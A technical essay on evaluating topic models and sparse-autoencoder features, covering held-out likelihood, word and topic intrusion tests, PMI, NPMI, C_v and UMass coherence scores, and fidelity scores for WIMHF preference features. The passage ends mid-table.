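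Wallach, Murray and colleagues argued in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (2009) that the field needed a measure that didn't depend on any one application, and they considered held-out probability the natural choice. Calculating it exactly is intractable, so researchers have to estimate it, and several papers had used the harmonic mean method even though its inventors had expressed reservations about it. Wallach and colleagues' experiments showed that the common estimators were unlikely to be accurate. Researchers also used held-out probability to choose the number of topics, but *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014) found that it tends to favour more topics than the data contain.

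Better arithmetic can't fix a more basic problem. The model predicts a word through the sum $\sum_k \theta_k \beta_{k,w}$, and different topics can produce the same sums. Replace the two topics of the example by the blends

$$A' = 0.9A + 0.1B, \qquad B' = 0.1A + 0.9B.$$

The four documents had shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of topic A. If their shares of $A'$ are 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, every word in every document keeps exactly the same probability. With these shares, the mixed topics predict the documents as well as the original topics did, even though the hospital topic now includes "goal" and "referee", with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03.

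### Asking people

Chang and colleagues compared held-out likelihood with human judgement for three models: LDA, pLSI and the correlated topic model. pLSI, which is older than LDA, fits each document's topic proportions separately, with no distribution from which to draw them. Blei and Lafferty's correlated topic model lets some topics occur together more often than others. Blei, who helped to invent both LDA and the correlated topic model, also co-wrote this study. Each model had 50, 100 or 150 topics, and the texts were 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average log probability per word on the 20% of documents that they held out, where values closer to zero are better.

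| Collection | Topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| | 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| | 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| | 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
| | 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

The correlated topic model scores best in three of the six rows. It also scores best in five of six on a second measure, the average rank that a model gives to the words a document contains. Its largest lead over LDA is on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where its perplexity is about 1,615 and LDA's is about 1,680.

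In the word intrusion task, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw six words in random order: the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that nobody could reject it just for being rare. Most people find the intruder in {dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow}. In {car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire} they have to guess. If $\omega_k$ is the intruder for topic $k$ and $i_{k,s}$ is the word that worker $s$ picked, the topic's model precision is the share of the $S$ workers who were right:

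$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k).$$

Eight workers did each task, and guessing would find the intruder one time in six. A topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored high. Another topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. The model had put "taxis" in the topic, so at most one worker found the real intruder. These wrong answers are useful because they show which word doesn't fit the topic.

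The topic intrusion task tests the link between topics and documents. The worker read a title and a few opening sentences, and then saw four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three were the document's largest topics and the fourth was a random topic with a low share. The score, called topic log odds, compares the share $\hat\theta_{d,*}$ of the true intruder with the share $\hat\theta_{d,s}$ of the topic that worker $s$ picked:

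$$\mathrm{TLO}_d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \left(\log \hat\theta_{d,*} - \log \hat\theta_{d,s}\right).$$

Suppose the true intruder has a share of 0.01, six workers find it, and the other two pick topics with shares of 0.2 and 0.3. The score is $\tfrac{1}{8}\left(\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.2} + \log\tfrac{0.01}{0.3}\right) \approx -0.80$. A perfect score is 0, and rejecting one of the document's main topics lowers the score more than rejecting a minor one. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored near the top, while the article "Book" scored near the bottom because it covers history, science and commerce.

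The correlated topic model did worst with people on both tasks, while LDA was usually best at word intrusion. Blei and Lafferty's account of why the correlated model predicts well helps explain its poor results with people. On articles that *Science* published in 1960, its perplexity was about 10% lower than LDA's after a few words of a document, because it could use one topic to predict a related one. Correlations between topics help predict the next word, but they don't make the topics any clearer.

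Chang and colleagues also reported that likelihood and human judgement were negatively correlated. This finding is less secure, because it rests on only nine fitted models per collection. The word intrusion test may also have been unfair to the correlated topic model because, as they point out, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one shown and therefore fit. This explains the topic intrusion results less easily, because the intruder in that test was a topic with a low share of the document. At a minimum, the study shows that one can't choose the most readable model by picking the one with the best likelihood.

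### Preference prediction in WIMHF

Topic modellers also evaluated topics by using them as features in a classifier. Blei and colleagues replaced 15,818 word features of Reuters stories with 50 LDA features and classified the stories better in almost all cases. The blog post *evaluating topic models* (2008) objected that such a score is "cloaked behind classification", which may obscure the distinctions the topic model is meant to capture.

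WIMHF's headline score is of this kind. Movva and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to all 32 activations to predict which response the annotators chose. For comparison, they ran a regression on the full embedding differences, and they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the best achievable score. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
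|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

(The 67% is the mean of the five shares. Dividing the mean gains, 0.172 by 0.266, gives 65%.)

This is a good result with about four features active per pair. Features unrelated to the annotators' choices would score about 0.5, so the set as a whole clearly carries information about those choices. The exception is HH-RLHF, where the features lose a good part of what the embeddings contain, and the embeddings fall far short of the reward model. The feature "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" comes from that dataset.

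A good AUC can't show that any single feature is a single concept, for much the same reason that likelihood couldn't vouch for a topic. Suppose that $z_1$ tracks refusals and $z_2$ tracks lists, and that the regression computes $-0.6z_1 + 0.4z_2$. Now replace them by two muddled features, $u = z_1 + z_2$ and $v = z_1 - z_2$. Since

$$-0.1u - 0.5v = -0.6z_1 + 0.4z_2,$$

the regression on $u$ and $v$ makes identical predictions and has an identical AUC. The muddled pair would be active more often, so the SAE's sparsity limit gives some protection, but the prediction score gives none.

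A good concept can also score low. In Community Alignment, the feature "emphasizes outdoor, nature-based activities" has a coefficient of −0.02, compared with −0.37 for writing in narrative prose instead of a list, so it barely helps predict which response people chose. It may still be a good concept that the annotators don't care about, and it is part of the answer for someone who wants to know how the responses differ.

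A similar gap between readability and usefulness appears in SAEs trained on the internal states of language models. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and scored each on interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well a judge could use a feature's written description to predict where the feature would be active. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state to change what it writes. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one was better at steering about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that steered best, the correlation vanished.

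Movva and colleagues had three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rate 47 predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. But the raters judged whether each feature's phrase was clear and whether they could easily decide if a response fit it. A phrase like "asks for clarification" would pass even if the feature behind it grouped unrelated responses. An intrusion test instead shows people the items themselves, without the phrase.

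### Intruder sentences

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the word intrusion test to SAE features in a language model. These features have no top words, so the test uses 32-token excerpts instead. Each trial has four excerpts that activate the feature and one intruder that activates a different feature but not this one. The four activating excerpts come from the same decile of the feature's activation strengths. Highlights mark the tokens that activate the feature, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

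The test covered 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The authors took it themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. It generally scored lower than the humans, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human labellers agreed with each other at 0.87, and Claude agreed with them at 0.86 and 0.69. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, found only 27% of the intruders. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people, who knew the method well and were working with short excerpts.

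Sampling by decile matters for WIMHF, which describes a feature from its top 5% of values but computes the effect on win rate from every pair with a non-zero activation, however weak. In Paulo and Belrose's test, human accuracy was 78% on the strongest deciles, well above the overall average. They also ran a variant in which the feature was active in all five excerpts but one came from a different decile. If activation strength had no bearing on meaning, a judge could only guess. Given one weak excerpt and four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So for many features, weak examples differ visibly from strong ones, and a test on strong examples alone would miss this.

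Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the intrusion test into a pass-or-fail test. Boltz-1 predicts protein structure, so they used stretches of 33 amino acids in place of text excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and a feature passed if the judge found the intruder in at least half of 24 to 54 trials. Of 141 features, 17 passed; 61 would have passed if they had only needed to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. The stricter threshold seems better for features that somebody intends to act on, because the judge can beat chance on a feature and still be wrong in most trials.

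### A version for response pairs

A WIMHF feature describes a difference between two responses, so each item in the test has to be a pair. One trial could go as follows:

1. Choose a band of activation strength, such as the strongest or weakest fifth of the non-zero values, and take four pairs from it.
2. Turn round every pair with a negative activation, so that the left-hand response always has more of the supposed concept.
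3. Add a fifth pair on which this feature is zero and another is active. Match it to the four on subject and on the difference in length.
4. Shuffle the pairs, hide the description, and ask which pair doesn't differ from left to right in the same way as the others.

WIMHF might call a feature "asks for clarification instead of giving advice". In four of the pairs, the left-hand response would then ask a question and the right-hand one would give advice. The intruder pair might instead contrast a list with a paragraph.

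Signed features also allow a stricter intruder: a fifth pair from the same feature with its two sides swapped. Its subject and wording can't reveal it as the intruder, because it differs from the other pairs only in which side asks the question. A feature that passes with ordinary intruders but fails with reversed ones probably picks out a type of conversation rather than a direction of difference.

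How many trials does this take? If the feature means nothing to the judge, each trial succeeds with probability 0.2, and the probability of passing by luck in $n$ trials is

$$\sum_{x \ge n/2} \binom{n}{x}\, 0.2^x\, 0.8^{\,n-x}.$$

The last column of the table is for a hypothetical feature whose intruder the judge finds 65% of the time, the human average in Paulo and Belrose's test.

| Trials per feature | A meaningless feature passes | Expected lucky passes among 32 meaningless features | A feature with true accuracy of 65% passes |
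|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.05 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.70% | 0.22 | 93% |
| 24 | 0.098% | 0.03 | 96% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.00007 | 99% |

For a set of 32 features, 24 trials per feature are enough, but ten are too few. With 24 trials, a feature whose true accuracy is exactly at the 50% pass mark would pass only 58% of the time, so features that score near the mark should get more trials. If each activation band is scored separately, each band needs this many trials. Jedryszek and Crook ran six trials per decile, which is enough for an overall score but too few to score each decile, because guessing gets three or more out of six right 10% of the time.

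Testing 32 features in one band, with 24 trials each, takes 768 trials and requires reading 7,680 responses. A language model can do that cheaply. People would have to judge a sample instead, which is needed anyway to check whether the model agrees with them on this material.

### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

An intruder can be easy to spot from the positions of its highlights alone. Jedryszek and Crook found that a rule based only on these positions would have been right 80% of the time if they had placed the intruder's highlights at random. They therefore copied the positions from genuine examples, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20%. Paulo and Belrose placed the intruder's highlights at random, so some of the accuracy they report may come from a similar cue.

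Even without that cue, the judge in the protein study relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted. A mechanical rule that compared only the mix of highlighted amino acids was right in 36% of all 5,640 trials, compared with 34% for the judge, and it passed 16 of the 17 features that the judge passed. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine examples, the judge was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. Length and formatting could similarly influence a judge's choices between response pairs. A tester should run a few crude rules on the same trials, such as picking the pair with the most unusual difference in length, and distrust any feature that the rules pass as easily as the judge does.

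A good feature can also fail an intrusion test. LMArena has one feature for refusing the user's request and another for avoiding sexual roleplay. If the intruder for the refusal feature comes from pairs in which one response declines a sexual request, it may look like one more refusal. Chang and colleagues suspected the same problem with correlated topics. Drawing intruders from several other features and reporting accuracy separately for each would reveal the problem.

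A low score may be due to a problem with the judge. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge to 16 tokens of output, it scored 17% on features known to track a single amino acid, compared with 97% when they allowed 512 tokens. It also scored higher when the intruder came last in the list (40%) than when it came first (28%). Shuffling the list controls for this order effect, and testing the judge on a few features with an obvious meaning, such as the use of bullet points, would show whether it can do the task at all.

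A pass mark of 0.5 doesn't quite rule out a feature that mixes two concepts. Suppose that half of a feature's pairs show one concept, half show another, and the intruder shows neither. One trial in eight will happen to draw four pairs of the same kind, and the intruder is then obvious. Half of the trials will draw three of one kind and one of the other, which leaves two odd ones out and a coin toss between them. The remaining three in eight draw two of each, and a shrewd judge can find the intruder because it is the only pair without a partner. Such a judge would average

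$$\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac38 \times 1 = 75\%.$$

A judge who guesses in the two-and-two case would average 45%. As with "taxis", the pattern of wrong answers reveals the mixture. If several judges reject the same genuine pair, they have probably found the second concept.

Finally, some categories make sense only to people who know the material. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns before fitting their models, because workers in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. This made the test fairer to the workers, but the topics they judged were different from those a historian would get from the full text. One WIMHF feature in LMArena is "claims it can generate images instead of stating it can't". Someone who doesn't know that many chatbots produce only text might see four pairs with nothing in common. A low score from that person may reflect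 their unfamiliarity with chatbots as much as a problem with the feature, so test-takers should know the dataset about as well as the people who will use the results.

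## Automatic coherence scores

An intrusion test needs several people for every topic, and a developer may fit hundreds of versions of a topic model before choosing one. Machine translation researchers had a similar problem until they found formulas that tracked human judgement well enough for everyday use. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) sought a formula that would take a topic's ten most probable words and return a number close to the rating people would give.

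"Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence" fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and had nine people rate 237 of the topics from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). All nine gave a 3 to the topic beginning "space, earth, moon, science" and a 1 to the one beginning "king, bond, berry, bill". The paper also tested fifteen formulas for scoring topics automatically, which drew on the WordNet dictionary, Wikipedia or Google searches. The most consistent formula counted how often two words occur near each other in Wikipedia.

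### PMI, UMass, NPMI and C_v

Slide a window of ten words along the text of Wikipedia. Let $p(w_i)$ be the share of windows that contain the word $w_i$, and $p(w_i, w_j)$ the share that contain both $w_i$ and $w_j$. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_i, w_j) = \log\frac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}.$$

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. A topic's ten words make 45 pairs, and its score is the mean or median of their PMI values. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.78 with the raters' combined scores. A single rater's correlation with the other eight was 0.73 to 0.82, so the formula matched the group's scores about as well as one rater did.

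Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, did without Wikipedia. Their score, which researchers now usually call UMass, uses only the documents that the topics came from. If $D(v)$ is the number of documents that contain the word $v$, and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the topic's top words in order of probability, the score is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{D(v_m, v_l)+1}{D(v_l)}.$$

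Each term is roughly the log of the probability that a document with the higher-ranked word also contains the lower-ranked one. Adding 1 to the count of shared documents avoids taking the log of zero. One topic, from abstracts of medical research, began with "aging", "lifespan" and "globin", a blood protein. Of the 487 abstracts that contained "aging", 53 also contained "lifespan", which gives $\log(54/487) = -2.2$. None contained "globin", which gives $\log(1/487) = -6.2$. The topic mixed ageing with blood diseases. It scored −357, compared with −167 for one of the best topics.

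PMI has a bias towards rare words. If two words always occur together, their PMI is $\log(1/p)$, which grows as the words get rarer. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found topics about biology and physics with a much higher PMI than a topic about schools and universities, although people gave them all the top rating. They therefore adopted normalised PMI, or NPMI, from work on word combinations:

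$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(w_i, w_j)}{-\log p(w_i, w_j)}.$$

NPMI runs from −1 to 1. Suppose one word occurs in 2,000 of a million windows, another in 1,000, and both in 200. By chance, we would expect them together in two windows, so the PMI is $\log 100 = 4.61$ and the NPMI is $4.61/8.52 = 0.54$. The table compares this pair with some others.

| First word | Second word | Together | PMI | NPMI |
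|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 9.21 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.21 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.51 | 1 |

In each of the first three rows, a fifth of the windows that contain the second word also contain the first. Only the words' frequency changes, yet the NPMI nearly doubles. So normalising reduces the bias towards rare words but doesn't remove it.

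The last two rows show that any two words that always occur together get a perfect score of 1, however common they are, even if they appear in only ten windows in a million. In practice, common words hardly ever appear only together, because they have too many uses. "City" turns up in every sort of article, whereas "basidia", the spore-bearing cells of some fungi, rarely turns up outside articles about fungi.

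Röder, Both and Hinneburg proposed the fourth common score, $C_v$, in 2015. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each top word gets a vector of its NPMI values with all the topic's top words, usually computed from counts in 110-word windows. These vectors are combined into a topic vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the word vectors and the topic vector. Two words that seldom appear near each other can therefore still raise the score if both appear near the same other words.

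### The human ratings behind NPMI

Lau and colleagues compared these formulas with human judgement on the topics from Chang and colleagues' intrusion study. Those topics came from three models, each run at three sizes on two collections. Lau and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate every topic on the three-point scale. The table gives the correlations, using word counts from a large corpus of the same kind of text that the topics came from.

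| Comparison | Wikipedia | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and human ratings, averaged per model | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| PMI and human ratings, averaged per model | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| NPMI and human ratings, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One rater and the other raters, single topics | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| NPMI and word intrusion, single topics | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Human ratings and word intrusion, single topics | 0.67 | 0.64 |

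The first row is the main reason topic modellers felt able to compare models by NPMI alone. But each correlation in that row comes from only nine fitted models, all of them LDA or close relatives of it. Even if the nine were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.98, and three sizes of the same model are hardly independent.

The last row shows that the two human tests agree only moderately. One business topic had "loch" among its top words. Raters still gave it a high score, because one odd word barely affects the rating, but only a quarter of the people in the intrusion test found the real intruder. A formula can't match both tests closely when they differ this much.

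### Neural topic models

In the following years, researchers developed many neural topic models, which learn topics by training a neural network, often using word embeddings. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined forty papers that introduced such models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier work, but none included a human evaluation. Most reported NPMI. The same topic can get a different NPMI score depending on the corpus used for word counts, but only ten papers said explicitly which corpus they used. Only five had clearly tuned all the models they compared.

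Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing comparison. They fitted 50 topics to articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* with each of three models: LDA; D-VAE, a neural model whose structure stays close to LDA; and the embedded topic model (ETM), which builds its topics from word embeddings. They prepared the text the same way for all three, tried the same number of settings for each, and kept the version of each model with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen crowdworkers judged each topic in a rating task and a word intrusion task. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that the eight annotators per topic in the older studies were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

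D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores, and LDA was a clear second. On Wikipedia, D-VAE averaged 0.256 and LDA 0.156 over the top five words. Human judgments didn't reverse this ranking, but they didn't support such a large gap. All the models had average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and people found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time. D-VAE did better in the intrusion task, but LDA did better in the ratings.

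Across individual topics, NPMI had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with intrusion accuracy and 0.34 to 0.48 with the ratings, depending on the collection and the source of the word counts. These ranges exclude counts from a small held-out set, which did worse. $C_v$ did about as well as NPMI. These correlations are much lower than those Lau and colleagues reported, although the two studies used different kinds of correlation.

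To estimate how often such scores would mislead a researcher, Hoyle and colleagues drew two sets of 50 topics at random from the 150, treated them as the output of two competing models, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then counted the cases in which a score showed a significant difference but people's judgements showed no meaningful one. With NPMI, 31% to 48% of the significant differences were false in this sense. With $C_v$, the range was 19% to 45%, so about a fifth were false even for the best combination of score and corpus. The opposite error was also common. When NPMI showed no difference, people saw one in about half to three-quarters of the cases.

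Rare vocabulary is part of the explanation. The workers said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. One of D-VAE's best topics by NPMI consisted of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae". People who knew the words rated it 2.6 on average, and people who didn't rated it 2.1. Another, from the *New York Times*, consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". Its NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it 1.6. A topic with "city", "mayor", "state" and "governor" had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every worker found its intruder.

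Crowdworkers' unfamiliarity with the words in specialist topics, such as the fungus topic, explains only part of the problem. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, NPMI agreed better with the remaining answers, with rank correlations of up to 0.59, and D-VAE's results improved. But even with the best score, about one in six of the significant differences was still false.

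### Specialised and time-ordered collections

Newspapers and encyclopedias are unlike most texts that people want to analyse. In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine (2021) asked how informative coherence scores are for specialised collections in applied work. They objected that the scores imitate human tests that don't resemble how people use topics. They proposed judging a topic by whether people can easily label it and agree on the label. Hoyle and colleagues report that Doogan and Buntine also found that a score may not predict interpretability in a new domain.

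Prouteau and colleagues tested this on 16,917 articles from philosophy-of-science journals. They fitted six kinds of model with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, and five philosophy students, who knew the subject, did the word intrusion task. Top2Vec, which groups documents by their embeddings, had the highest $C_v$ at every size (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found its intruders least often (69% of the time). BERTopic, which also uses embeddings, had the second-lowest $C_v$ at every size (0.52 to 0.62), but the students found its intruders most often (90%).

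Across all six kinds of model, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.6. With only six points, this could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error for single models are wide, according to the paper. The result for Top2Vec is harder to dismiss because its intruders tended to be less similar to the topic than those of other models, which should have made them easier to find.

Collections that span many years cause a different difficulty, because the vocabulary of a topic can change. A topic about digital technology may begin with "desktop", "software" and "internet" and end with "smartphone", "app" and "cloud". A reader recognises one subject, but the early and late words may rarely occur together. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, had three annotators rate 120 such topics, from two models and three collections. For the six combinations of model and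 collection, the rank correlations between an automatic coherence score and the human ratings were −0.26, 0.01, 0.43, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.61. Each figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 topics, but the spread is somewhat wider than chance alone would usually produce.

The same study asked GPT-5.5 whether a topic's early and late words meant the same thing. Its scores agreed well with people's judgments for one of the models (0.50 to 0.72) but not for the other (0.45, −0.09 and −0.19). A language model may work better than a word count, but researchers need to check it on their own kind of material too.

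### How the scores came to mislead

Researchers validated NPMI on count-based models that nobody had built to score well on it. They then used it to rank a different class of models and choose their settings. A high score indicated a readable topic as long as readability was the main cause of high scores. Once researchers kept only the highest-scoring versions, they favored anything else that raised NPMI, such as rare vocabulary, as much as readability. Hoyle and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

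In 2011, Mimno and colleagues altered LDA so that words that often share a document would reinforce each other in the same topic. This directly raised their own coherence score, both on average and for the ten worst topics, but the number of topics that experts called bad didn't fall significantly.

Using word embeddings is a more direct way to get a high score. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that several ways of learning word embeddings amount to compressing a table of PMI values. Hoyle and colleagues point out that a topic model that uses such embeddings could therefore produce word lists with a good NPMI without explaining the documents well. Their own experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because ETM, the model built on word embeddings, had the lowest NPMI.

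Top2Vec fits the suspicion better. It learns its embeddings from the collection itself and picks the words closest to the centre of a group of documents as that group's top words. Words are close together in such a space largely because they occur in similar contexts, and $C_v$ measures much the same thing. BERTopic also groups documents by their embeddings, but it picks its top words by how much more frequent they are in one group than in others. This difference may well explain why the two models scored at opposite ends of the range, although nobody has tested it by swapping their word-picking steps.

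### Scores for features learned from embeddings

A WIMHF feature has no top words, so NPMI doesn't apply to it directly. Prouteau and colleagues suggest embedding-based coherence scores for topics, because embeddings carry general knowledge that word counts from one collection lack. Averaging the embedding similarity of the texts or pairs that activate a feature most would be easy, but the score would be close to circular if an SAE learned the feature from the same embeddings.

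Let $w$ be the feature's direction and $x_i$ the embeddings (or difference vectors), all scaled to length 1. Suppose that every selected item has $x_i \cdot w = c$. Each vector then consists of $c\,w$ and a remainder $r_i$ at right angles to it, so that

$$x_i \cdot x_j = c^2 + r_i \cdot r_j.$$

If the remainders have nothing in common on average, the average similarity is $c^2$, whatever the texts are about. For example, it is 0.36 when $c = 0.6$. A high value means the direction accounts for a large part of these vectors, which SAE training is meant to achieve anyway.

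The score doesn't distinguish one concept from a mixture of two. For example, suppose the directions for "refuses" and "uses lists" are at right angles, and a discovered direction lies halfway between them. Half of the selected items contain only the first concept and half only the second, each with a strength of 0.85. Each item then has a dot product of $0.85/\sqrt{2} = 0.6$ with the halfway direction. Items of the same kind have a similarity of $0.85^2 = 0.72$ and items of different kinds have a similarity of 0, so the average is again 0.36. An intrusion test would have a good chance of exposing this mixture. Scoring the items with a second embedder would help only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's peculiarities.

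Girrbach and Akata report that SAE topics are more coherent than those of eight other topic models. They avoided circularity in one respect by having a language model, Phi-4, judge the word lists. On average across five text collections, with 50 topics, Phi-4 found the intruder 54% of the time for SAE topics and 45% for the best competitor. It rated word relatedness at 77 out of 100 for SAE topics and 70 for the best competitor.

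But Girrbach and Akata had already used word embeddings to help make the lists. To merge the SAE's features into topics, they averaged the embeddings of the words in each feature's fitted list and joined features with similar averages. Topics merged this way tend to contain related words even if the SAE features are poor, and the competing methods had no such step. Girrbach and Akata also used distances between word embeddings to measure how distinct the topics are. To find out how much the SAE contributes, one could apply the same merging to the competing methods' topics or to word lists from random directions.

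The step that fits the word lists affects the scores. One setting determines how much of each text a general list of frequent words should explain. With the same number of topics, changing only this setting lowered the relatedness rating from 78 to 70, a larger difference than the lead over the best competitor. The intruder score was steadier, at 53% to 56%, so the lead on that score is better evidence.

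Phi-4 found the intruders in D-VAE's topics only 21% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. People in Hoyle and colleagues' study found 70% to 80% of the intruders for all three of the study's models, including D-VAE. The two studies used different collections and vocabularies, and Girrbach and Akata drew the words from a topic's top 20 rather than its top 10. Still, a gap this wide makes it hard to know how well the competing models were working.

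They also tested whether topics fit their documents. When an SAE topic was active in a document, Phi-4 judged it relevant 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the best competitor. Even so, a coherent list of words often didn't seem to describe the text. For someone who wants to know what a dataset contains, this failure matters more.

### Coherence as a filter

The best defence of these scores is that they still catch bad topics, and were never meant to choose between good models of similar quality. In Mimno and colleagues' data, two experts judged 148 topics, of which 37 were bad. Of the 20 topics with the lowest UMass scores, 15 were bad, four were intermediate and one was good. Of the 20 with the highest scores, only one was bad. It combined "cortex" with "fmri" (a kind of brain scan), two words that often appear in the same document but mean different things. A random good topic had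 an 87% chance of outscoring a random intermediate or bad one.

That filter is useful, but it misses many bad topics. Deleting the 20 lowest-scoring topics would have removed 15 bad ones and left 22 among the remaining 128, reducing the share of bad topics from 25% to 17%. The choice of formula also matters. On the same topics, PMI separated good topics from the others only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it had done so well on news and books a year earlier.

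The defence also helps to explain why Hoyle and colleagues found weaker correlations. They had chosen their models by NPMI, and most of the remaining topics were decent. A score that mainly detects bad topics will show weaker correlations when few bad topics are left. This makes their results compatible with the older ones, but also means the score is least informative when used as researchers most often used it, to compare the best versions of several models.

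Cost was the original reason for replacing people with automatic scores, but it is a weak reason for a set of 32 features. Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,085 on all their surveys, which covered 300 topics and two tasks. Someone who trains many SAEs may still want an automatic score to discard obvious failures or decide which features to check first. To report that one set of features is more coherent than another, they should show the items to people.

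## Written descriptions, fidelity scores and control features

For a WIMHF feature, the closest counterpart to a coherence score is fidelity, which measures how well the feature's phrase predicts its activations. Movva and colleagues calculate it for each of the five candidate phrases that GPT-5 writes. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judges 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active. It answers +1 if the phrase applies more to response A, −1 if it applies more to response B, and 0 if it fits neither. The fidelity is the Pearson correlation between these labels $a_i$ and the activations $z_i$:

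$$r = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}.$$

The barking-dog pair had an activation of −1.12. Given the phrase "asks for clarification instead of giving advice", the judge should answer −1, which would raise the correlation.

A feature passes if its best candidate's correlation differs significantly from zero at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features tested. Averaged over the seven datasets, the mean fidelity was 0.33 and 19.6 of 32 features passed.

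### What it takes to pass

With 32 features, each test has to reach $p < 0.05/32 = 0.0016$. For 300 pairs, that corresponds to a $t$ statistic of about 3.19 with 298 degrees of freedom, and since $t = r\sqrt{298/(1-r^2)}$, the lowest passing correlation is

$$r = \frac{3.19}{\sqrt{3.19^2 + 298}} \approx 0.18.$$

A feature can pass with a fidelity score of 0.18, which means the judge's labels account for about 3% of the variance in its activations (0.18² ≈ 0.03). At the mean score of 0.33, they account for about 11%.

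These percentages look worse than they are, because a label with three values can't follow an activation that varies continuously. Suppose that the strengths of the active pairs follow an exponential distribution (many weak, few strong) and that the judge always picks the correct side. The correlation is then $1/\sqrt2 = 0.71$, so even a perfect phrase would score well below 1. If the judge is right on a share $q$ of the pairs and wrong on a share $w$, regardless of strength, the fidelity is $0.71\,(q-w)/\sqrt{q+w}$. Very different judgements can produce the same score:

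| Fidelity | If the judge always picks a side | If the judge is never wrong but often answers "neither" |
|---|---|---|
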